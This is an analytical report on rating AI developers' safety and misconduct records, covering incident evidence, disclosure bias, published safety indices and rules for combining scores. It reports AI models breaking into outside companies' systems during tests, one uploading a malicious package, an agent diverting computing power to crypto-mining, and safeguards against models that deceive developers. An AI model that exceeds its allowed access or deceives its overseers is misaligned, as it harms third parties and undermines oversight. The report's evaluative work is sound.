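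Claude was one component of Maven, a military system that the software company Palantir runs. Defense One (2026) stressed this when others were describing the whole system as Claude-based. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. None of these accounts establishes what, if anything, Claude did with this particular target.

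In a later test, the evaluation startup Vals gave several AI models satellite images of the school and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials in which Vals said the images were real, more often than any other model. Anthropic agreed that the results were unacceptable and said that the uses in the report broke its rules and that it had begun developing further safeguards. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* notes that the test does not show that Claude contributed to the strike. The result belongs with the tests of how models behave, because including it in a misconduct record would make an unproven accusation look stronger than it is.

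Anthropic may be unable to settle the question itself. Amodei told Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, that the company cannot see exactly how the military used its models. A rater can't fairly treat that ignorance as an admission, but it can assess Anthropic's decision to supply a model for targeting without any way to find out what happened when a strike went wrong. There is good evidence that Anthropic made that decision.

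It helps to record a developer's role in each case, such as sole producer, component supplier or financial backer. Google allegedly provided money, staff and technology to Character.AI, which is a weaker connection than it has to Gemini. The Grok case is complicated because Ofcom is investigating X, the social network, for its handling of illegal content. xAI built Grok and has owned X since 2025, so it makes sense to attribute the incident to xAI, but a ruling against X would not by itself show that xAI built Grok carelessly.

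### Severity and the company's response

Severity depends on how many people were harmed, how badly, and whether the harm can be undone. A rater should score it separately from the strength of the evidence. The Minab strike is extremely severe, but the evidence against Anthropic is weak. The ROME incident is well established, but the only known harm was the loss of some of Alibaba's own computing power. If a rater gives both a middling score, readers can't tell which charge is grave and which is well supported.

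The size of a fine is a poor measure of how serious the misconduct was. New Mexico's two child-safety judgments against Meta total $942 million. In the separate case over Meta's false statements, a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Ranking misconduct by these amounts would make misleading the public about matters such as data privacy more than 26 times as bad as endangering children. The amounts reflect which law the state used, how it counted violations and what the law allowed for each.

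Court orders are limited in the same way. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly said he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm because of free-speech protections and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A rater should not treat the lack of such an order as a finding that the algorithm was harmless.

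Alongside the harm, the record should say what the company did about it, how quickly, and whether anyone independent has checked that the response worked. DeepSeek never replied to Wiz, but its exposed database became inaccessible within about half an hour of Wiz's first attempts to make contact. xAI (now called SpaceXAI) replied publicly within days, but its January fix left out the separate Grok app. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) describes measures the company has since added to stop British users of the app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content. OpenAI told the Institute that it can quickly withdraw a faulty model worldwide. A rater can give that claim some credit because the company did so publicly when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

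### Broken commitments

Broken promises need their own section of the record. They may harm nobody, at least for a while, and the evidence is usually the company's own documents, so there is less need to grade how strong it is.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Some of the revised pledges, including Anthropic's, depend on what competitors do. Changing a pledge makes a company's other promises less reliable, but it is a different failing from reaching the threshold and carrying on, which would expose people to a danger the company itself had defined as unacceptable.

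A simple count of weakened pledges would also favor companies that never made one. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, so it had nothing comparable to weaken. A rater can correct for this by scoring each developer's current promises as well as how well it has kept past ones. Anthropic would lose points for weakening a pledge but might still rank above DeepSeek.

A developer can also do better than its written pledges. Altman said that OpenAI paused training after its models broke into another company's systems in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* considers this a potentially big step but notes that Altman did not say whether the pause covered every model or only the one involved. If the pause was substantial, OpenAI deserves credit for it even though no pledge required it.

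California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some promises legal force. It requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. In February, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for extra protections for such models, to guard against an AI that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place.

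OpenAI responded that the protections apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in the company's tests, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

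When Nolan reported the dispute on February 10, no authority had made a finding, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On that evidence, the legal breach is an allegation. A rater can be more confident that OpenAI released a high-risk model under a rule whose wording it considered ambiguous, because the company accepts this narrower criticism.

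SB 53 lets companies write most of their own rules, so a developer with a detailed, demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework. Recording only violations would reward vagueness, so a rater would also need to score the quality of the framework.

### Disclosure bias

A company that looks hard for its own failures and publishes them will have a longer record than one that doesn't. Several incidents in 2026, in which AI models entered real companies' systems during tests, show how large this effect could be.

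Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed both the setup and the models' behavior, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

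OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the attack and worked out some of the technical details, but did not identify the culprit. OpenAI then discovered that its own models were responsible and disclosed it. If it had not done so, the incident might have been recorded as a break-in by unknown attackers, with no effect on OpenAI's rating.

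Disclosure can lead to further entries in a developer's record. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face in their lawsuits, and that Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A rater who records the break-in, the admission and the lawsuit separately would penalize OpenAI three times for one event that it helped bring to light. The rater should record them as one entry, with the lawsuit added as a later development.

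Raters should still count an incident in full when the company discloses it. The break-ins happened, and the companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test. Raters should credit the disclosure under the company's response and record who found the problem first. If outsiders discover most of a developer's incidents, its own monitoring is probably weak or it is keeping quiet about what it finds. If a developer has disclosed nothing, the rater should also ask whether it has looked for incidents.

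### Adjusting for exposure

More people using a product means more chances for something to go wrong. OpenAI would probably face more lawsuits than Mistral even if their chatbots were equally safe, because far more people use ChatGPT. The usual correction is to divide the number of incidents by the number of users.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 million | 20 million |
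| Serious incidents on record in one year | 40 | 4 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Assumed share of incidents that become public | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated total incidents | 50 | 20 |
| Estimated incidents per million users | 0.06 | 1.0 |

A has ten times as many recorded incidents as B, but B has four times as many per million users. If B's incidents are also less likely to become public, the gap grows to 16 times. This correction depends heavily on a guess about disclosure. If the two percentages were swapped, both developers would have the same estimated rate, 0.25 incidents per million users. Raters should therefore either publish results for several disclosure assumptions or leave the correction out of the number and explain the problem in words.

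Small counts also make these rates uncertain. B has only four recorded incidents, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 per million, based on a standard 95 percent interval for counts of rare events. One more lawsuit would raise its recorded rate by a quarter.

The number of users is often the wrong measure of exposure. For suicides linked to chatbots, a rater would ideally know how many vulnerable people use the product and for how long. For break-ins during testing, the relevant figure is the number of tests. Developers that release their model weights can't count their users, because anyone can run a copy. A rater who changes the measure from case to case needs to say so, since a company will prefer whichever measure makes its rate look lowest.

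Raters should not discount deliberate wrongdoing because a developer has many users, since a company with a billion users has no more excuse for lying to them than a company with a million. Adjusting for exposure also matters less when a rater is assigning blame for total harm, because a low rate across a huge number of users can still mean many deaths. The adjustment is most useful for comparing how safe similar products are and for predicting what would happen if a smaller developer grew.

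### What databases and mandatory reports can supply

Public incident databases save a rater some searching. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects cases from news stories and other public reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that gathers them automatically from the press, and the Institute cites one of its entries for the breach at Mistral. These databases are good for finding cases and following them over time. But they depend on what journalists notice, so well-known companies and dramatic harms are likely to get more coverage than, say, a privacy failure at a developer few reporters follow. An entry also doesn't establish who was at fault, and the number of entries doesn't measure misconduct.

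Mandatory reporting should reduce disclosure bias, because companies can no longer choose whether to disclose. Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Most of the entries discussed here, including the Grok images and the suicides, would probably fall outside the definition.

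The EU's AI Act has a wider definition. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide that a model helped to cause could qualify, as could mass production of sexualized images of real people. Companies and regulators may disagree, however, about whether the model led to the harm.

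Outside raters will see little of this information. SB 53 exempts the incident reports from California's public records law and provides for anonymized, aggregated public summaries each year, starting in 2027. A summary might show that serious incidents had doubled without revealing which developer was responsible. The EU's rules also protect confidential business information. Regulators could use the reports to check a company's record, but outside raters can't unless the company agrees to share them. Raters could ask every developer to publish the incident reports it files, with security details removed, and list the developers that refuse.

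## How published ratings turn evidence into grades

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth and latest edition of the AI Safety Index in July 2026. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins that developers disclosed over the summer or the lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October. The models the index examined, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also have successors.

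### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Institute chose nine companies, mainly from those whose models ranked highest in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten.

Staff then filled in a grading sheet for each of the six domains, recording their findings on each company for each of the 37 indicators. They used company documents, press reports, benchmark results, other groups' research and a 35-question survey they emailed to the companies on April 20. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a response, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The sheets also summarize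 the Chinese rules on each subject. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary safety promises, and the Institute thinks this may be partly because their government sets expectations through laws and technical standards.

Seven outside reviewers received the sheets. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter grade in each.

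The sheets describe what each letter grade should mean, so that reviewers judge companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another. In Current Harms, a C means occasional moderate failures, with serious harms mostly under control, and an F means widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms. The scale leaves reviewers to decide how much a wrongful-death lawsuit should lower a company's grade, and whether supplying a military counts as a failure at all.

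The Institute also set no weights for the indicators within a domain, because it wanted the experts to emphasize what they thought most important. It acknowledges that this makes grades less consistent between reviewers. If a developer has good test results and a bad incident record, each reviewer decides privately how much the results make up for the record. Readers see the average and selected comments, because the individual grades are confidential.

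After that, the arithmetic is simple. The Institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains equally. The July edition gives the domain results only as letters, but the Future of Life Institute published the numbers in its December 2025 edition, which used the same method. Anthropic's scores then were 3.18 for Risk Assessment, 2.43 for Current Harms, 2.65 for Safety Frameworks, 1.22 for Existential Safety, 2.82 for Governance and Accountability, and 3.74 for Information Sharing:

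(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 2.67

Information Sharing contributed nearly a quarter of that total, while Existential Safety, the domain that includes safety research, contributed less than 8 percent. Almost two-thirds of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI came from Information Sharing and Current Harms. Anthropic had published the most safety papers of any developer, but that was not the main reason it came first.

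One reviewer can noticeably change a company's score. If seven people grade a domain and one of them lowers the company's grade from B to F, the domain score falls by 0.43 and the overall score by 0.07. If only three people grade it, which was the minimum in the December edition, the same change reduces the domain score by 1.0 and the overall score by 0.17.

### The July 2026 results

| Developer | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
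|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
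| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Scores round down to letter grades. Anthropic's 2.65 for Safety Frameworks in December earned a C+, which starts at 2.3, although it was much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-. An F therefore covers everything below 0.7, so two companies with an F can have quite different scores.

Rounding down also makes some changes look bigger than they are. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. (The Institute's table and Axios give the new grade as C, though one passage in the Institute's report still has C+.) Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI is 0.05 short of a passing grade.

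Rankings can mislead too. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and its score improved from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score because xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta was the only company rated in both editions whose overall score rose. The news agency report that NDTV carried mistakenly swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

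### What each indicator is worth

Because reviewers choose their own emphasis, nobody outside the panel can say exactly how much the incident record counts. Each domain is worth one-sixth of the overall score, or 16.7 percent. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each would count for an equal share of that 16.7 percent.

| Domain | Number of indicators | Weight of each, if equal |
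|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

On these figures, the record of major safety incidents counts for about 1.9 percent of the final score. Technical safety research and a company's record on whistleblowers each count for about 4.2 percent. A developer whose incident record went from an A to an F would lose only 0.07 points overall. In the July results, a loss that size could change the order of just one pair of adjacent companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart.

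Two of the Information Sharing indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Each is worth about 1.7 percent, and together they are worth 3.3 percent, more than the incident record. Giving some credit for answering questions about safety is reasonable, but it is harder to see why a company's view on a proposed ban should matter almost as much as whether its products have hurt people.

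The survey probably affects grades by more than its 1.7 percent weight, because the answers also serve as evidence for other indicators. In 2025 xAI answered the survey, describing who handled whistleblowers' reports and how the company protected whistleblowers, and got a D for governance. In 2026 it did not answer and got an F. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and rose from a D to a D+. Other evidence also changed, so these two cases show only that the survey may have mattered.

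Three of the four governance indicators deal with whistleblowing. They cover how open a company is about its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and what has happened to employees who spoke up. With equal weights, these three indicators make up 12.5 percent of the total, nearly seven times the share of the incident record. Only the last concerns past conduct, so a company can earn credit for a well-written policy and lose credit for ignoring it. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that bars someone from criticizing it) and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

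All these weights are notional, and reviewers could depart from them. A reviewer could ignore the incident record or let it decide the whole Current Harms grade, so its real weight is somewhere between zero and 16.7 percent. The upper end would be enough to change the top of the table. If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F for Current Harms because of its reported link to the Minab strike, its overall score would have dropped by at least 0.45, putting it behind OpenAI. The reviewers evidently did not treat the strike that way, since Anthropic received the best Current Harms grade of all nine companies.

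### Current Harms before and after the new indicators

The incident and military indicators were new in July, but comparing July's grades with December's may not show how a misconduct record affects a grade. Adding the indicators raised the domain's total from seven to nine without giving the domain more weight. If all indicators counted equally, the benchmarks' share of the domain fell from 57 percent to 44 percent.

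| Developer | December 2025 (7 indicators) | July 2026 (9 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.43) | B- |
| OpenAI | C- (1.77) | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.10) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.33) | D- |
| Z.ai | D (1.00) | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ (1.43) | C- |
| xAI | F (0.57) | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ (1.67) | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | F |

Grades rose for Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and fell for Meta and DeepSeek. xAI already had an F, the lowest grade. OpenAI's rise is the most surprising change because the new incident sheet has more about deaths linked to its chatbot than about deaths linked to any other company's.

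Reviewers cited the Raine lawsuit among the harms that had lowered grades, so the incidents did count. OpenAI might have received a B without the lawsuit. But several other things changed between the editions, and any of them could have moved the grades.

The benchmark results changed because the Institute tested newer models. On AIR-Bench, which measures how reliably a model refuses requests it should refuse, Z.ai's score rose from 0.55 to 0.94 and xAI's from 0.40 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. All seven companies with results in both editions improved on a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety but did slightly worse on TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness. A reviewer who trusted AIR-Bench more than TrustLLM would have had good reason to raise Z.ai's grade, whatever the incident sheet contained.

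Some of the test data was also missing. Meta had no results on any of the four benchmarks in July, so reviewers had to grade it on the other five indicators. Google's result on a social bias test is listed as 0.00, but the printed average of 0.87 for the whole group of tests is correct only if that result is excluded. Including it would lower the average to 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67. The zero may mean that the test did not run properly, but reviewers had to decide how to interpret it.

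The panel also changed, with two of the eight December reviewers leaving and one new reviewer joining. The earlier panel already knew about the harms that later got their own indicator. In its December recommendations, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to be less adversarial toward alleged victims. It also suggested that Google consider distancing itself from Character.AI. Some of these harms may therefore have already lowered the December grades. If so, adding an indicator for them would have made less difference.

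The other domains offer a limited comparison, because the Institute added no indicators to them. DeepSeek's grade fell in all four domains where it had been above an F. In governance it went from a D to an F, although it had no published whistleblowing policy in either edition. Its fall in Current Harms therefore looks like part of a general decline, perhaps caused by harsher grading. Meta, by contrast, rose in four domains, stayed at an F in Existential Safety, and fell only in Current Harms. That would fit the new indicators having lowered its grade, and reviewers did mention the New Mexico verdict and Meta's sexualized chatbots. But Meta is also the company with no benchmark results, so even this case is unclear.

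The Institute could settle this by asking the same reviewers to grade the same sheets with and without the two new indicators. Outsiders can't tell from what it publishes, because each reviewer gives a single letter grade for the whole domain.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch fixed its weights in advance. He last updated the site in September 2025, so it is now a historical example, but its arithmetic is easier to follow than the Institute's. The site scored companies from 0 to 100 percent in seven categories of work on catastrophic risk, with weights of 27, 21, 14, 12, 12, 8 and 6 percent. A company's total was the weighted sum of its category scores. A ten-point improvement in the heaviest category therefore added 2.7 points to the total, while the same improvement in the lightest added 0.6.

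Anthropic's total was 27 percent, which happens to be the same number as the largest weight. Safety research supplied about a third of it:

9 (safety research) + 18 (all other categories) + 0 (misconduct) = 27

The last term is zero because the site had no category for misconduct. Lawsuits, retaliation against employees and harm to users could lower the total only if they led Stein-Perlman to revise a score for one of the company's safety practices. Leaving misconduct out is defensible for a site about preventing catastrophes, but it means that Anthropic's 27 percent did not measure the company's general conduct.

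The same research counted for several times more here than in the Index. In December 2025 the whole Existential Safety domain supplied less than 8 percent of Anthropic's Index score, and research was only one of that domain's four indicators.

Stein-Perlman had to use judgment to choose the fixed weights, but a reader who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the rating. A reader who thinks the Institute's reviewers gave too little weight to Minab can't do this, because the reviewers didn't use fixed weights.

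### SaferAI

SaferAI scores a company's written safety framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. It groups the criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The Index's Safety Frameworks domain uses the same four headings as its indicators.

The individual criteria show differences between companies that a single letter grade hides. For example, Anthropic has the better framework overall, but Meta's is more specific on one criterion, how a company looks for dangers that nobody has yet listed. According to the Institute's sheet, Meta runs exercises to work out whether a model's new abilities could create new kinds of risk. Anthropic's documents specify no such step before release, though the company relies on expert advice, its own research and monitoring of models already in use.

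Another criterion is the threshold for harm. Anthropic's compliance framework covers large-scale harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would meet Anthropic's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's.

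SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, but its July 2025 results are the most useful for comparison because the Institute published numerical domain scores later that year.

| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | Index score for Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | Index score as a share of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.65 | 66% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.55 | 64% |
| Meta | 22% | 1.62 | 41% |
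| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.45 | 61% |
| xAI | 18% | 1.50 | 38% |

The panel's scores are about twice as high as SaferAI's for most companies, and three times as high for Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored Anthropic at 35 percent, while the panel gave it a C+ under the same headings. Neither figure is wrong, since SaferAI measures how much of an ideal framework a company has written and the panel uses school grades with looser definitions. But a journalist who quoted the percentage would give a much worse impression of Anthropic than one who quoted the grade.

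The two also disagree about Google DeepMind, which SaferAI placed just below Meta and the Institute's panel placed far above Meta. Timing may explain some of the difference. Google published a new version of its framework in September 2025, after SaferAI's July results, and the panel praised the new version for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers.

A framework rating doesn't measure whether a company follows its framework. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own rules over GPT-5.3-Codex would not have changed the quality of its framework. A company could raise its SaferAI score by writing stricter rules, even if it then broke them.

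### The White House commitments study

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct by scoring 16 companies with a rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 54 percent.

The 16 companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero in this study means that the company had published nothing that met the rubric, though its models may still be guarded. Companies have a good reason to keep their security arrangements quiet, since a detailed description could help a thief. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little assurance. Companies could address this by letting an independent auditor inspect their security and publish a conclusion without the details.

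The Future of Life Institute faced the same shortage of evidence. It says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it, so it looks at how they test for cybersecurity risks instead. Nondisclosure therefore lowered a company's score in one rating but didn't directly affect scores in the other. Compared with marking companies down for nondisclosure, leaving the subject out benefits both those that keep good security secret and those with bad security.

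OpenAI could rank first in the study and second in the Index because the study counted only companies' own disclosures, so the wrongful-death suits could not lower OpenAI's score. The 83 percent is good evidence that OpenAI documents its work on those commitments, but weak evidence about anything they did not cover.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index has the simplest combining rule. It has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each one it satisfies. IBM scored 95. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

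That fall is an imperfect measure of declining openness, for much the same reason that the Current Harms grades are hard to compare. The researchers had added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and new indicators on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use. Even so, companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release, which outsiders would need to know about to investigate many kinds of harm.

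A rating that counts disclosures gives equal credit for good and bad news. A company that fully reported a serious failure could score higher than one that had no failures and published little. This is a strength if the aim is to encourage openness, because it avoids the disclosure bias that affects misconduct records. But the score doesn't measure whether what the company disclosed was acceptable.

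xAI shows how much depends on what a rater means by transparency. In the same month that it tied for last place here, the Future of Life Institute gave it 2.20 for Information Sharing, the fourth-best score of eight and well above Meta's 0.85. The Institute's reviewers gave weight to Elon Musk's frequent public statements about extreme risks and to xAI's release of its system prompt, the standing instructions that its chatbot receives. They also noted that xAI had published the prompt after two controversial incidents involving alleged unauthorized changes to it. The Stanford-based index is concerned mainly with how companies build their models and what happens when people use them, and on those subjects xAI had disclosed very little.

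## Choosing a rule for combining the scores

The rule for combining a developer's scores determines how far a good score can make up for a bad one. The AI Safety Index averages its six domain grades with equal weight. A rater could apply several other rules to the same grades, and each suits some purposes and fails at others. The letter grades the Index published in July 2026 show how much the choice matters for real developers.

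### Weighted averages and geometric means

A weighted average multiplies each score *x* by its weight *w* and adds the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with weights that add up to 1

A weighted average works well when the scores measure much the same thing, such as five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A good result on one test can then reasonably make up for a poor result on another. It works badly when the scores concern things that people would not trade against each other, because a point lost on one score can always be offset by the same gain on another. A developer with a terrible incident record can make up for one more lost point with the same amount of research as a developer with a clean record.

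The weights are also easy to misread. A rater who puts 30 percent on incidents and 10 percent on research probably means that incidents matter three times as much, but the weights only set how many points on one score make up for a point lost on the other. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes this as an inconsistency between how people choose weights and what the weights do. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) applied a statistical measure of influence to six well-known indices and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the measured influence.

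A measure does little to separate developers who all score about the same on it. The Index gives all six domains equal weight, but the July grades for governance range from F to B (3.0 points), while those for Existential Safety range only from F to D+ (1.3 points). Governance can therefore move two developers up to half a point apart overall, and Existential Safety only 0.22.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights the formula is:

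G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Changes to low scores affect a geometric mean more than changes to high ones. If Anthropic raised its Existential Safety grade from D+ to C-, its geometric mean would rise by 0.11. The same 0.4-point step in Information Sharing, where it already has a B+, would add only 0.05. Either step would raise a plain average by 0.07. The OECD notes that a geometric mean therefore gives those being rated a stronger reason to improve their weakest areas, which makes it a good choice for a rating meant to push developers to fix their worst failings.

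Multiplying the scores has a weakness: if an F counts as zero, a single F makes the whole product zero. A developer with five A's and an F then scores the same as one with six F's. A rater can avoid this by giving an F a small positive value, but the results then depend heavily on which value the rater picks.

### Minimums, caps and gates

The simplest way to rule out compensation is to use the lowest score:

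S = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Taking the lowest score as the overall rating suits dangers for which one weak point is enough to cause harm. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies this idea to the whole industry, on the grounds that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every chatbot and use the one that provides it. The idea fits a company's research and its treatment of whistleblowers less well, because doing badly at one doesn't make the other worthless.

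Taking the minimum can also hide the misconduct it seems designed to catch. In the July grades, every developer's Existential Safety grade is its lowest, or tied for lowest, so the minimum of the six domains is always that grade and the other five have no effect. For example, Anthropic's grade for Current Harms could fall from B- to D+ without changing its score.

A cap keeps the average but limits it when a developer has a serious failing on its record:

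S = the smaller of the average and the cap *c*, if there is a serious failing; otherwise the average

A cap is useful when a rater thinks a failing should rule out a good grade without cancelling the developer's other scores. Suppose the Index had capped the overall grade at C for any developer with a D+ or lower in some domain. All nine developers have such a grade, but only Anthropic and OpenAI average more than a C on the published letter grades, so both would drop to exactly 2.0, erasing the difference between them. Anthropic would also have less to lose, because its average could fall by half a point before its grade changed.

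A gate is stricter. A developer has to reach a minimum standard *t* on a particular measure before its other scores count:

S = the average, if x ≥ t on the required measure; otherwise the developer fails

Gates suit requirements that a rater considers basic and that developers can clearly meet. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards would make a good gate because it requires only defenses that other developers already use. But the results depend heavily on where the rater sets the threshold. If the Index had required at least a C- in Current Harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would have only just passed, and Meta would have failed along with xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If it had required a C- in every domain, all nine developers would have failed, and the rating would no longer have distinguished Anthropic from Mistral.

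Since a single entry in the record can trigger a cap or a gate, the evidence for it has to be strong and the harm serious. The Minab strike would not qualify because the evidence is not strong enough, nor would Alibaba's crypto-mining agent, because the harm was not serious enough. The New Mexico verdict against Meta would meet both conditions, if a rater accepts that a case mainly about social media belongs in a rating of AI developers.

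### A fixed deduction for each offense

Some raters may prefer to start with a score for achievement and take points off for misconduct. If a developer has a research score *R* and *k* offenses that cost *d* points each, its final score is:

S = R − d × k

Suppose Developer A has a research score of 60 and three offenses, while Developer B has a research score of 40 and one offense.

| Cost of each offense | Developer A | Developer B |
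|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 45 | 35 |
| 10 points | 30 | 30 |
| 15 points | 15 | 25 |

A leads B by 20 points on research but has two more offenses, so B ranks first if the rule deducts more than 10 points per offense. Nothing in the evidence shows whether 5 or 15 is the right deduction. A rater who chose the deduction after seeing the records could put either developer first.

The result also depends on how the rater counts offenses. If A persuades the rater that two of its offenses were one incident, the break-even deduction doubles to 20 points, and A is ahead again at 15 points an offense. A fixed deduction works best for breaches that are alike and easy to count, such as missed deadlines for incident reports, and poorly for a record that includes both a leaked database and a death.

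A rater could set a larger penalty for greater harm and multiply it by the probability that the allegation is true. This is more sensible than a flat penalty, but it merges severity with strength of evidence. An allegation worth 50 points with a 10 percent chance of being true would lower a developer's score by 5 points, the same as a proven offense worth 5.

### Pairwise comparison and separate scores

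Another approach compares developers two at a time and ignores the size of the gaps. For each pair, the rater adds up the weights of the measures on which each one is ahead:

P(A, B) = the total weight of the measures on which A scores higher than B

A ranks above B if P(A, B) is larger than P(B, A). The OECD recommends methods of this kind when the goals are equally legitimate and a rater does not want success in one to offset failure in another. They also suit letter grades, because a rater doesn't have to decide how much better a grade of B is than a grade of C.

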